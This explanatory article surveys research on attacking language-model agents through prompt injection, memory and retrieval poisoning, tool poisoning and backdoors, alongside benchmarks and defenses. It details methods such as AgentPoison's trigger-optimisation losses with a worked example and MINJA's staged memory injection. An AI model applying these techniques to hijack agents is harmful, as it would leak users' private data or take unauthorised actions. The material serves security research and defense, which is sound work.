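# Berkeley research on poisoning and hijacking the memory, retrieval and tools of language-model agents

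## How agents use memory, retrieval and tools

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a user's task in steps. At each step, the model can call a software tool, receive its output and use that output to choose the next step. Tools range from a web search to functions that send an email, pay a bill or run a command. Many agents also have a long-term memory, which stores information in one session and retrieves it in later ones. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now have long-term memory.

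With these additions, an attacker can gain more than the bad answer they would get by tricking a plain chatbot. For example, someone who tricks an agent with access to an inbox may make it send the user's bank details to a stranger. Dawn Song's and David Wagner's groups at the University of California, Berkeley, have worked on this problem since 2024 with partners elsewhere. They attack agents through memory, knowledge bases, tools and code execution, and they build and test defenses.

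### One request, step by step

Our running example is a simulated email assistant that Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) built for their experiments in *Trojan Hippo Bench*. It has two tools for reading the inbox (one fetches everything, one searches) and three for sending, replying and forwarding, and it stores information about the user across sessions. Suppose the user types, "Answer Maria's email about the budget meeting and suggest my usual time."

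1. The program assembles the model's input. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the user's request.
2. The program searches the memory for entries that resemble the request and adds what it finds, perhaps a note that the user likes to meet on Tuesday mornings.
3. The model produces a tool call: a request to run a named function with stated arguments, here an inbox search for Maria and the budget. The model runs nothing itself. The surrounding program does that.
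4. The program appends the result to the model's input. Maria's email, whatever it contains, now sits in the same text as the user's request.
5. The model continues from this longer text and calls the reply tool. It can go round this loop many times before it writes a closing message to the user.
6. The program writes something from the session to memory, such as a new fact about the user or a record of what the agent did.

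Not every agent follows this pattern exactly. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a planner, which breaks the task into steps, from an actor, which carries them out. A simple agent uses one model for both jobs, but a larger system may use separate models. Agents also differ in when they search memory, with some doing so at every turn and others only once per task.

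### How memory finds the right entry

Das and colleagues tested four ways of storing and recalling information. The baseline keeps the conversation history in the model's input, with no separate store, and drops the oldest text when the input is full. With an explicit list, the model calls a tool to update the list when the user asks it to remember something, and the program shows the model the full list at every turn. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) splits past conversations into chunks, 512 characters each by default, and adds to the model's input the eight chunks closest to the user's current message. Mem0, a widely used open-source package, uses a separate model to condense each turn into short facts, reconciles them with the facts already stored, and supplies the ten that match best.

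RAG and Mem0 both use embeddings to measure how close two texts are. OpenAI's developer documentation defines an embedding as a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A small distance between two of these lists suggests that the texts are closely related. A question about when someone is free to meet can therefore be close to a note about Tuesday mornings even if the two share no words, a connection that an ordinary keyword search would miss.

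Many agents use the same method to learn from past tasks. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), whose AgentPoison attack targets exactly this mechanism, describe the memory as a set of pairs. Each pair holds a key *k*, which is an earlier request, and a value *v*, which is the solution that went with it. An encoder *E* turns the new request *q* and every key into embeddings, and the program compares them by cosine similarity:

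similarity(*q*, *k*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*k*) / (‖*E*(*q*)‖ × ‖*E*(*k*)‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The program takes the *K* pairs with the highest scores and gives them to the model as worked examples.

That formula does not depend on who wrote an entry or whether it is true. If an attacker gets a text into the store and it lies near the user's query, the search returns it as readily as a genuine note. People can read through a notepad-style list, but Das and colleagues point out that a malicious entry in a vector store (a database of embeddings) leaves no trace the user can inspect.

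### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

In step 4 above, the program pasted a stranger's email into the model's input. A conventional mail client can handle such an email safely because it treats the body as text to display, but a language model has no built-in division between instructions and content. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, classify this as an old kind of security flaw, which arises when commands and content travel over one channel. Early payphones signaled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line, so a caller who played that tone into the handset could phone for free. SQL injection exploited the same weakness in databases. An attacker could type a database command into a web form, and the application would insert it into its query. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) credits the programmer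 Simon Willison with drawing the parallel to SQL injection when he named prompt injection in 2022.

Engineers fixed both older flaws by separating the channels. Databases now accept the command and the user's data as distinct arguments. The same repair is much harder for a language model because natural language has no grammar that marks where a command ends and the data begins.

Developers label the parts of a model's input with special markers that show whether a passage comes from the user, a tool, or the model's own earlier reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether models rely on these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only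 the effect of the label.

The researchers then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. Text written in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when they labeled the entire conversation as user text. So the model's internal state depended on the text's style, and the labels made almost no difference.

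That example is one conversation in one model, but a broader test of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data is consistent with it. The attack worked 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% of the time where it measured the most.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Chen and colleagues propose giving the model two separate inputs and training it to follow instructions in only one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* argues that no training reliably makes a model maintain this separation and that other software has to enforce it from outside.

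### Four kinds of attack

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker gets instructions into the user's own message. This can happen to an honest user who, for example, relies on a third-party service to write prompts.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the conversation but plants instructions in content the agent will later read, such as an email, a web page or a product review. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check the inbox, where a malicious message leads it to send private information to an address the attacker chose. The attacker learns whether the attack worked by checking whether the information arrived.

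Memory poisoning puts false or malicious entries into an agent's memory or knowledge base to steer it in later sessions. The term covers attackers with quite different capabilities. Kim and colleagues apply it to someone who can manipulate the memory directly, while the attacker in *Trojan Hippo Bench* can only send an email and relies on the assistant to store the harmful part. That second attack uses an indirect injection to poison the memory, so the two categories overlap.

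A backdoor is a behavior that stays hidden until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, switches it on. Attackers can plant one in the model during training, in the system prompt or, as with AgentPoison, in the agent's memory. An email assistant with a backdoor would handle Maria's message normally and misbehave only when a request contained the trigger.

All of these differ from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get past the model provider's safety rules. In an injection, the user is usually the victim, and the injected request may look harmless, such as a request to forward an email. Filters that look for offensive or dangerous content will therefore miss many injections.

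### AgentDojo

Researchers need a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to compare agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely adopted suite for indirect injection, and was released with four simulated environments and 74 tools. A user task is an honest request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending a security code from the inbox to an outside address. The suite pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment and hides the injection where untrusted text would naturally appear, in an email body or a file.

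| Environment | User tasks (2024) | Injection tasks (2024) | Pairs (2024) | Pairs (version 1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

The figures for version 1.2.1 come from *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection. More than half of the pairs now come from Workspace, so any comparison of older and newer results needs to account for the version each one used.

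Ordinary code does the scoring. After each run, a function inspects the environment to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. They report three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack.
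- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Some later papers use the middle measure more loosely. *SecOPD*, for example, counts any pair in which the agent completes the user's task, so the same run can be a success for both the user and the attacker.

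In 2024, models solved fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's user tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's injection tasks against seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and a single attempt succeeded between 0 and 2.2% of the time. They inserted each goal as a bare instruction, whereas the 2024 attack presented it as an important message, so some of the drop may come from the plainer wording.

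A better reason for caution is that a low AgentDojo score is rather weak evidence about attacks outside the suite, though it is good evidence about those in it. In the same experiment, Gong and colleagues also wrote injections that aim for a result close to the right one but wrong, such as an announcement that gives 11 a.m. for a workshop that starts at 10. A model that refuses to mail out a security code may still tell Maria the wrong time. With three tries per case, these injections succeeded 7.5 to 32.4% of the time in AgentDojo's environments, compared with 1.5 to 5.9% for the suite's own goals.

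### Agent Security Bench

AgentDojo also leaves out memory that lasts from one task to the next. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more of the agent. It includes direct and indirect injection, memory poisoning, a backdoor in the system prompt, and mixtures of these. Each of its ten scenarios, which include e-commerce, finance and autonomous driving, has one agent and a set of ordinary tasks. The attacker adds one of 400 attack tools to the agent's toolkit and tries to get the agent to use it.

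Attack success in ASB is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent uses the attacker's tool. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, and a task counts as complete once the agent has used all the tools the task requires. Percentages from ASB and AgentDojo are not directly comparable, because ASB's measures are based on which tools the agent called and AgentDojo's are based on what changed in the environment.

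ASB's results show why attack success rates should be read alongside performance on ordinary tasks. Of the 13 models in the 2024 tests, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average attack success rate, 19%, but it also completed none of its ordinary tasks. Its low rate was probably due partly to incompetence, since a model that cannot follow a plan will also struggle to carry out an attacker's instructions. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues multiply utility, the share of ordinary tasks completed, by one minus the attack success rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 43.56%. It completed every ordinary task, but 56.44% of the attacks on it succeeded.

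Memory poisoning looked like a minor threat in those tests, with an average success rate of 7.92%. Das and colleagues have since achieved success rates of up to 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, using attack emails that they refined automatically against each type of memory. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the ASB figure is no longer a reliable guide to the risk.

### The people behind the research

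Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs developed AgentDojo, and researchers at Zhejiang University and Rutgers developed ASB. The Berkeley groups use such suites and add their own attacks, defenses and tests.

Song's group often works with Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Wenbo Guo of UC Santa Barbara. Both co-wrote the survey by Kim and colleagues, and Guo also worked on *AGENTVIGIL*. Wagner's group produced *StruQ* entirely at Berkeley. Other papers in this line were collaborations with first authors at other universities. Zhaorun Chen, the first author of *AgentPoison*, was at the University of Chicago, and Song was one of four co-authors. Debeshee Das, the first author of *Trojan Hippo Bench*, is at ETH Zurich, and the other five authors include Wagner and two Berkeley colleagues.

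## Listing an agent's entry points and choosing an attacker to test against

Before testing an agent, an assessor needs to know where attackers could get in and what they can already do. Kim and colleagues built a framework for this from 128 papers on agent security, dating from 2023 to October 2025. It starts with the agent's design, then lists the kinds of attacker, how they can get in and the harm they can cause.

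### Seven design choices

The map describes an agent along seven dimensions, each ranging from rigid to flexible. Kim and colleagues define three levels for each dimension, though a real agent can fall anywhere between them. The last column below shows the levels for the simulated email assistant from *Trojan Hippo Bench*.

| Dimension | Least flexible | Moderately flexible | Most flexible | Email assistant |
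|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No outside data | Predefined outside sources | Any outside data | Most |
| Access sensitivity | No sensitive data | Predefined sensitive data | Any sensitive data | Most |
| Workflow | Simple chat | Steps fixed by the developer | Steps chosen by the model | Most |
| Action | Text replies | Replies and retrieval | Replies, retrieval and changes to the outside world | Most |
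| Memory | None | Within one session | Across sessions | Most |
| Tool | None | Known tools | Any tool | Moderate |
| User interface | Text only | Image previews | Interactive web elements | Least |

The assistant is at the most flexible level on five of the seven. Anyone can email the user, the inbox may hold anything from payslips to medical letters, and the model chooses its own steps. It can also send email and remember what it has read. It is less flexible on the other two because it has a fixed set of five tools and the user works with it through plain chat.

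Kim and colleagues argue that flexibility generally makes an agent less secure, and that the effect depends on the kind of flexibility. Untrusted input, memory and tools add places to attack. Letting the model decide its own workflow gives an attacker more chances to divert it. Sensitive access, powerful actions and a rich interface make a successful attack more damaging.

### Attackers, routes and risks

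An external attacker cannot talk to the agent but can change something it will read. Kim and colleagues consider this attacker the most constrained of the three and highly realistic. There are three routes:

- Indirect prompt injection plants instructions in outside content.
- Malicious data injection plants bad data with no instructions in it, such as a false payment detail that the agent then uses.
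- Tool poisoning hides instructions in the name or description of a third-party tool, or malicious code in the tool itself.

A user-level attacker can put text into the agent's input, which is direct prompt injection. An internal attacker can reach the agent's components, and can either plant a backdoor in the model (model poisoning) or tamper with the agent's memory (memory poisoning). Kim and colleagues call internal access the strongest assumption and the most severe threat, but a less practical one.

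These categories depend on what the attacker can reach while the attack runs. They don't cover how much the attacker knew when preparing it, so a test should state both.

Anyone who has the user's email address can try indirect injection or malicious data injection against the email assistant. A filter that looks for commands won't catch malicious data such as an ordinary invoice with the wrong account number, because the invoice contains no commands. Attackers have little opportunity for tool poisoning while the developer supplies all five tools, but they have more once users can add their own. Direct injection requires the user to help unwittingly, for instance by pasting a prompt from a website.

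The map ends with seven risks, which tend to follow one another. The first is the number of untrusted interfaces. Three more concern the model: it may follow the wrong instructions, let data pass from any input to any output, or act on something it has made up. The last three are the consequences: leaked private data, unauthorized actions or corrupted data, and drained resources. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved several of these risks. An email brought a malicious document into the company's data, the agent's retrieval system retrieved it, and private information went to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything.

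### What removing one capability closes

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns part of this into a design rule. In any one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The email assistant has all three, plus memory. Each could go:

- If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, a stranger's injection never reaches the model. Someone who takes over a trusted contact's account could still deliver one.
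- If it has no access to private data, a hijacked assistant has little to steal. It is also not much of an email assistant.
- If it can write only to approved recipients, or needs the user's approval for each draft, it cannot freely mail data to the attacker. It may still give the user false information, and Meta warns that people may confirm a warning blindly.
- If it has no long-term memory, an email cannot influence later sessions through it. The email can still hijack the session in which the assistant reads it.

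The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* uses almost the same example and notes that such limits can make an agent less useful. For instance, an assistant that ignores strangers cannot answer a new customer.

Memory also weakens Meta's rule, which applies to one session at a time and treats each new session as a fresh start. Suppose the assistant reads a hostile email on Monday and stores part of it. On Friday it opens no email, so it appears to have only private data and the ability to send messages, but its memory search brings back the stranger's text. An assessor should therefore count long-term memory as untrusted input unless something controls what gets into it.

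### What the case studies found

AutoGPT is an open-source agent with more than 180,000 stars on GitHub. It can browse the web, edit files and run commands. Kim and colleagues traced five of its publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and what the developers did about each.

| Vulnerability | What could happen | Defense | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration overwrite (2023) | Injected instructions make the agent replace the settings of its own container, the isolated environment it runs in | Read-only settings | The injection |
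| Path traversal (2023) | Injected instructions make the agent overwrite its own source files, outside its workspace | Checks on file paths | The injection and possible data exposure |
| Terminal escape codes (2023) | Control codes in a web page change what the human operator sees on screen | Filter for such codes | Codes the filter misses |
| Cross-site request forgery (2024) | A web page sends the agent commands through a logged-in user's browser | Request tokens and stricter rules on which sites may connect | Malicious browser extensions and local programs |
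| Command injection (2024) | A forbidden command gets through behind a permitted one | A list of permitted commands, checked against the first word only | Chained commands |

Only three of the five depend on the model doing the wrong thing. The escape codes pass through the agent as plain data, and the forged request is a familiar web flaw, so a test consisting only of prompt injections would miss both. The command flaw does not need an attacker, since the model may chain commands on its own during a complicated task.

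All of the defenses target the consequences of an attack. When an attack starts with an injection, AutoGPT can still read the hostile page and follow its instructions. This is understandable, since Meta describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness in all language models. But if a defense blocks one outcome, the attacker can still use the same injection to pursue another.

Kim and colleagues also examined late-2025 versions of six other open-source agents. Three write code (Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) and three use the web (Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern). The coding agents mostly restricted actions and asked the user to approve risky ones, while the web agents filtered pages and hid passwords or other secrets from the model. None of the six tracked how untrusted data influenced later tool calls. All kept logs, but none automatically checked them for attacks. These projects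 change quickly, so an assessor should recheck these defenses in the version in use.

### The same attack under three attackers

Attackers have at least three ways to get an entry into an agent's memory, and each needs a different level of access. It would therefore be a mistake to leave memory poisoning out of tests of the email assistant, even though the survey assigns it to the internal attacker and a stranger cannot reach the assistant's memory store.

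Writing the entry directly, as AgentPoison assumes, demands the most access. The survey cites AgentPoison alongside MINJA, which needs no such access. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed MINJA for an attacker who is an ordinary user of an agent that stores everyone's past requests, along with its own reasoning, as shared examples.

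Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to return patient B's prescriptions whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks normal questions about A and adds a claim that A's data is now under B's name. The agent works this claim into its reasoning and saves the request and reasoning to memory. The attacker repeats this, shortening the added text each time, until the saved request looks normal. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves these examples and repeats the false step.

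In tests on agents running GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Dong and colleagues got malicious records into memory 98.2% of the time on average, and the agent then followed the malicious reasoning 76.8% of the time. By the survey's definitions, the attacker is user-level. However, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that the evaluation mostly used idealized or controlled settings, and *SMSR* (2026) notes that attacks succeed less often when the store already holds legitimate memories. The attack also requires a memory that users share, so it has little bearing on a private email assistant unless someone hijacks the user's account.

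The least demanding attack is to leave something for the agent to read. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) let the attacker add text to a single tool result, once, and then gave the agent more ordinary tasks. They counted only what happened in later sessions, where the text could affect the agent only through memory. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, to very different degrees. The attacker in *Trojan Hippo Bench* is also an outsider, but knows how the assistant is built.

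Deployed products are exposed too. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases in both ChatGPT and Claude. But a planted memory does not always lead to harm. In a separate test with an external memory manager, the whole attack on agents' actions worked 3 to 66% of the time, depending on the model, when the later request was close to the planted goal, and at most 5% when it was not.

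Companies have already tried this on the public. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, most of them behind buttons offering to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Results varied by assistant and over time, and Microsoft does not give a success rate. The case fits the survey's categories badly because the text arrives as the user's own message, which makes it a direct injection, yet the company only had to publish a link.

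A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what access the attacker had. If an outsider can poison the memory, an insider can too, but an attack that succeeds 90% of the time for someone who can write directly to the store may almost never work for someone who can only send email. A defense that holds against an insider should also hold against an outsider with the same goal, but one that stops outsiders may do nothing about an entry already in the store.

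### Sorting attacks by mechanism

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) breaks 98 sources down into 284 separate attacks and puts each in one of eight classes according to its decisive mechanism. It records the attacker's access separately, so memory poisoning isn't tied to one attacker. The largest class is attacks on tools and their descriptions (70), followed by prompt injection (57), attacks through reusable skills and other supply-chain components (51), memory and retrieval poisoning (34), computer-use and coding-agent attacks (24), backdoors (19), attacks between agents (18), and manipulation of goals or plans (11). These counts reflect what researchers have written about, which may differ a lot from what attackers do.

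They also follow each attack through a lifecycle in which someone inserts the malicious content, the agent comes across it, the model interprets it, and it takes effect. It may then persist or spread, and the last stage is detection and recovery. Recording when content is inserted separately from when it takes effect is particularly useful for memory, because 31 of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks took effect only when the agent recalled the planted content. A test that stops once the agent has read the hostile email would miss these attacks.

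The exact counts are uncertain. Two people coded the sources independently and produced 367 distinct attack records between them, of which only 164 appeared on both lists. When both had recorded an attack and assigned it a class, they chose the same class 79% of the time. They settled the differences afterwards, but another team could easily reach a total other than 284.

Truong-Le and colleagues give more information than the survey on how well defenses have been tested. They found 660 cases in which a source paired a specific safeguard with a specific attack. Researchers had tested only 278 of these pairings, and the protection was strong in 32. Recovery after an attack has received even less attention. Of 452 safeguards, only 16 repair a compromised agent or help its operators recover. This is a serious gap because a poisoned memory can remain after the email that caused it is gone.

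The survey is the better starting point for a new agent that nobody has attacked yet, because an assessor can fill in the seven dimensions from the design alone. It also covers mistakes the model makes without an attacker, which *Agents of Chaos* leaves out. *Agents of Chaos* is better for writing the test, because it has the assessor specify how the content gets in, what triggers it and what access the attacker needs.

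A sensible main test for the email assistant uses an attacker who can send email but cannot change the memory store or the user's messages. The hostile email arrives in one session, several ordinary sessions follow, and the attack succeeds only if the assistant leaks private data in a later one. A useful comparison is the same test with the malicious entry written directly into memory. If that attack succeeds much more often, the assistant is protected mostly by keeping bad entries out, and it has little defense once one gets in.

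## How a hidden trigger can take over an agent's retrieval

An attacker who can write directly to an agent's memory still has to get the agent to retrieve the malicious entry. If the entry resembles common requests, the agent will retrieve it often and someone will probably notice the agent misbehaving, but if it resembles nothing anyone asks, the agent may never retrieve it.

AgentPoison, which Chen and colleagues released in July 2024, gets around this by changing the victim's request as well as the memory. The attacker runs a search program to find a short phrase, the trigger, and puts it in every malicious entry. When a request contains the trigger, its embedding is close to those of the malicious entries, so the agent retrieves them as worked examples. The agent handles other requests normally because their embeddings lie elsewhere.

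### What the attacker needs

Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about the attacker:

- They can add a few entries to the agent's memory or knowledge base. The experiments used between 2 and 20.
- They have white-box access to the embedding model, so they can calculate how a change of wording would move a text's embedding.
- They can get the trigger into the victim's request.

The search program also needs a sample of ordinary requests, a summary of where the existing entries lie in the embedding space, and a way to run the agent's language model. So the attacker must know roughly what the memory holds, or have similar data.

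Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get write access if a third party hosts the memory, or if the agent relies on an unverified source such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. The Wikipedia case fits one of their three test agents, which answers questions from Wikipedia passages, but not their driving agent, whose memory holds records of past driving situations. An attacker would need an insider or a compromised supplier to change those records. *MemPoison* (2026) criticizes AgentPoison for assuming write access, because attackers can typically only talk to an agent.

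The embedding model is less of an obstacle because many such models are public, and Chen and colleagues report that triggers tuned on one often work on others. Later work on poisoning search collections, such as *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025), does not assume white-box access.

### How the trigger would reach the request

The assumption about the trigger is the hardest to justify. Chen and colleagues adopt it from earlier backdoor research, including *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which describes two ways a trigger could get into a user's request. The user might get help from a malicious prompt-writing service, or an attacker might compromise the chatbot or a formatting tool and alter the request on its way to the model.

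Someone in either position could instead write an instruction into the request, a direct prompt injection that needs no access to the memory. But a trigger need not contain an instruction, so a person or filter checking the request has less reason to flag it. This advantage matters when the agent's inputs are screened closely and its memory is not, so the threat is narrower than the attack's success rates might suggest.

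The attacker might also be the user. If many hospital staff share an agent, someone with an ordinary account could type a harmless-looking question that sets off entries planted earlier. The driving agent would be harder to attack this way because its request is a description of the car's speed and surroundings, written by software rather than typed by a passenger. The attacker would have to tamper with that software to add the trigger to the end of the request.

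Other attacks rely on words people use anyway. *Phantom* (2024) poisons a document collection to affect questions containing a word such as "nfl" or "olympics". In MINJA, the shared-memory attack described earlier, Dong and colleagues use a patient's ID, which anyone asking about that patient will include. A routine request, such as scheduling a meeting, triggers the attack in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), and a sensitive topic, such as health or tax, triggers the one Das and colleagues built. Yang and colleagues do not allow any change to the user's request.

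AgentPoison cannot easily use everyday words as its trigger, because a phrase that moves requests into an empty part of the embedding space is almost by definition one that ordinary requests do not contain. Accidental activation is therefore unlikely, but somebody has to get the trigger into a request.

### The two goals

Write *x* for the trigger and *q* ⊕ *x* for a request *q* with the trigger inserted, which can be anywhere in the text. Let *R*(*q*) be the *K* entries the agent retrieves for *q* from the poisoned memory. The attacker has a target action *m*, such as braking suddenly or deleting a patient's data, and *b* is the normal action for the request. Chen and colleagues then set two goals, with probabilities taken over ordinary requests:

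1. Maximize P[LLM(*q* ⊕ *x*, *R*(*q* ⊕ *x*)) = *m*], the chance of the target action when the trigger is present.
2. Maximize P[LLM(*q*, *R*(*q*)) = *b*], the chance of normal behavior when it is absent.

A search program cannot easily improve these directly. The usual method is to calculate how a small change in the input would change the result, but retrieval is a ranking, so a small change usually has no effect until it suddenly swaps one entry for another. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the two goals with four quantities that are easier to calculate. Each is a loss, meaning that lower is better for the attacker:

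minimize uniqueness(*x*) + *λ* × compactness(*x*)

subject to target(*x*) ≤ *η*₁ and coherence(*x*) ≤ *η*₂

The number *λ* sets how much compactness counts relative to uniqueness, and *η*₁ and *η*₂ are limits.

**Uniqueness** moves triggered requests away from ordinary ones. The attacker groups the embeddings of the genuine keys into *N* clusters with centers *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, and takes a sample *Q* of ordinary requests. With *E* as the encoder, the loss is

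uniqueness(*x*) = −(1 / (*N* × |*Q*|)) × Σ ‖*E*(*q* ⊕ *x*) − *c*‖

where the sum runs over every request in *Q* and every center *c*. This is the average distance from the triggered requests to the centers, with a minus sign so that a greater distance gives a lower loss. It serves both goals. Poisoned keys contain the trigger too, so they move away from ordinary requests, which then have little chance of retrieving them.

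However, because the formula averages distances across clusters, it doesn't specifically penalize being close to one of them. A trigger could still score well if it put requests far from nine clusters and right beside a tenth.

**Compactness** pulls the triggered requests together:

compactness(*x*) = (1 / |*Q*|) × Σ ‖*E*(*q* ⊕ *x*) − *Ē*(*x*)‖

Here *Ē*(*x*) is the average embedding of all the triggered requests in the sample, so the loss is the average distance of their embeddings from it. Users will ask different things, and the attacker can add only a few entries, but if the trigger outweighs the rest of the wording, those entries will be close to all of the requests.

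Both formulas use straight-line distance, while the agent ranks entries by cosine similarity, which depends only on the embeddings' direction. The two measures give the same ranking when every embedding has length 1, because the squared distance is then 2 − 2 × the cosine. If lengths vary, a trigger could improve its uniqueness score partly by making embeddings longer, which would not affect retrieval.

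**Target generation** checks that the retrieved examples actually produce the target action:

target(*x*) = −(1 / |*Q*|) × Σ *p*(*m* | *q* ⊕ *x*, *R*(*q* ⊕ *x*))

This loss is the model's average probability of choosing *m*, with a minus sign, so it always lies between −1 and 0. Chen and colleagues list the limit *η*₁ as 0.8, which every trigger would satisfy. They probably meant −0.8, which would require an average probability of at least 80%.

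If the attacker cannot see the model's probabilities, they can run it repeatedly and count how often it chooses *m*. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples this needs:

samples ≥ (64 / *ε*²) × (2*d* ln(12 / *ε*) + ln(4 / *γ*))

The estimate is then within *ε* of the true value with probability 1 − *γ*, and *d* measures how complicated the model's behavior can be. The paper calls this efficient because the number of samples grows only polynomially as *ε* shrinks. But even in the simplest case, *d* = 1, an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 89,000 samples. An attacker would presumably accept a rougher estimate without the guarantee.

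**Coherence** keeps the triggered request readable:

coherence(*x*) = −(1 / *T*) × Σ log *p*′(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)

The request with its trigger consists of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words), *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. Here *p*′ is the probability that a small language model, GPT-2 in the experiments, gives each token based on the ones before it. Gibberish gets low probabilities and so a high loss. This term is meant to get the request past people and filters that look for strange text, and does nothing for retrieval.

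### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a version of the email assistant stores past requests with their solutions and retrieves the two closest to a new request, so *K* = 2. The embeddings in this example are invented and have two dimensions, while real ones have hundreds. They all have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

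The memory starts with four genuine entries: meeting A at (0.96, 0.28), meeting B at (0.80, 0.60), invoice A at (0.28, 0.96) and invoice B at (0, 1). A user asks the assistant to arrange a meeting with Maria, and this request has the embedding (0.936, 0.352). Its similarity to meeting A is

0.936 × 0.96 + 0.352 × 0.28 = 0.997

The same calculation gives 0.96 for meeting B, 0.60 for invoice A and 0.35 for invoice B. The assistant correctly retrieves the two meeting entries.

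Now the attacker adds two poisoned entries, and the trigger gets into the meeting request. The table compares three possible triggers. The first three rows show where each trigger puts the texts that contain it, and the rest show how similar the triggered request is to each entry in memory. For each trigger, the assistant retrieves the two entries with the highest scores, shown in bold.

| | Weak trigger | Distant but scattered | Distant and tight |
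|---|---|---|---|
| Position of poisoned entry 1 | (0.60, 0.80) | (−0.96, 0.28) | (−0.60, −0.80) |
| Position of poisoned entry 2 | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−0.80, 0.60) | (−0.936, −0.352) |
| Position of triggered request | (1, 0) | (0.28, −0.96) | (−0.80, −0.60) |
| Similarity to meeting A | **0.96** | **0.00** | −0.94 |
| Similarity to meeting B | **0.80** | **−0.35** | −1.00 |
| Similarity to invoice A | 0.28 | −0.84 | −0.80 |
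| Similarity to invoice B | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.60 |
| Similarity to poisoned entry 1 | 0.60 | −0.54 | **0.96** |
| Similarity to poisoned entry 2 | −0.28 | −0.80 | **0.96** |

The weak trigger barely changes the meaning of a text, so the request stays near the other meeting requests and the attack fails. It also disrupts requests that don't contain the trigger. An ordinary request about an invoice, with an embedding of (0.352, 0.936), has similarities of 0.997 to invoice A, 0.96 to poisoned entry 1 and 0.94 to invoice B. The assistant therefore retrieves a poisoned entry for a request unrelated to the attack.

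The scattered trigger fixes that, since neither ordinary request is now close to a poisoned entry. But the triggered request and the poisoned entries are now in different empty areas. The agent retrieves Meeting A, with a similarity of zero, because it takes the closest entries available even when none is close.

With the tight trigger, both poisoned entries score 0.96 and every genuine entry scores below zero, so the agent retrieves only the poisoned ones. The ordinary requests still retrieve the same entries as before the attack. Their similarities to the poisoned entries range from −0.66 to −1.00.

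The combined loss ranks the three triggers correctly. With the three triggered texts as the sample, the midpoint of each genuine pair as a cluster center, and *λ* = 1, the total is −0.10 for the weak trigger, −0.73 for the scattered one and −1.70 for the tight one. Much of the improvement from the scattered trigger to the tight one comes from the compactness term, which falls from 0.82 to 0.20.

Chen and colleagues assume that the agent uses one encoder for both requests and stored keys. The poisoned entries work because the trigger then shifts both in the same way. Many document search systems use separate encoders for questions and passages, so a phrase that shifts a question may not shift a passage the same way.

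### How the search finds a trigger

Text changes one token at a time, so an attacker can't move a phrase smoothly towards an empty region. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, even a five-token phrase has far too many versions to try them all. Chen and colleagues start from a plausible phrase and improve it by repeatedly substituting tokens.

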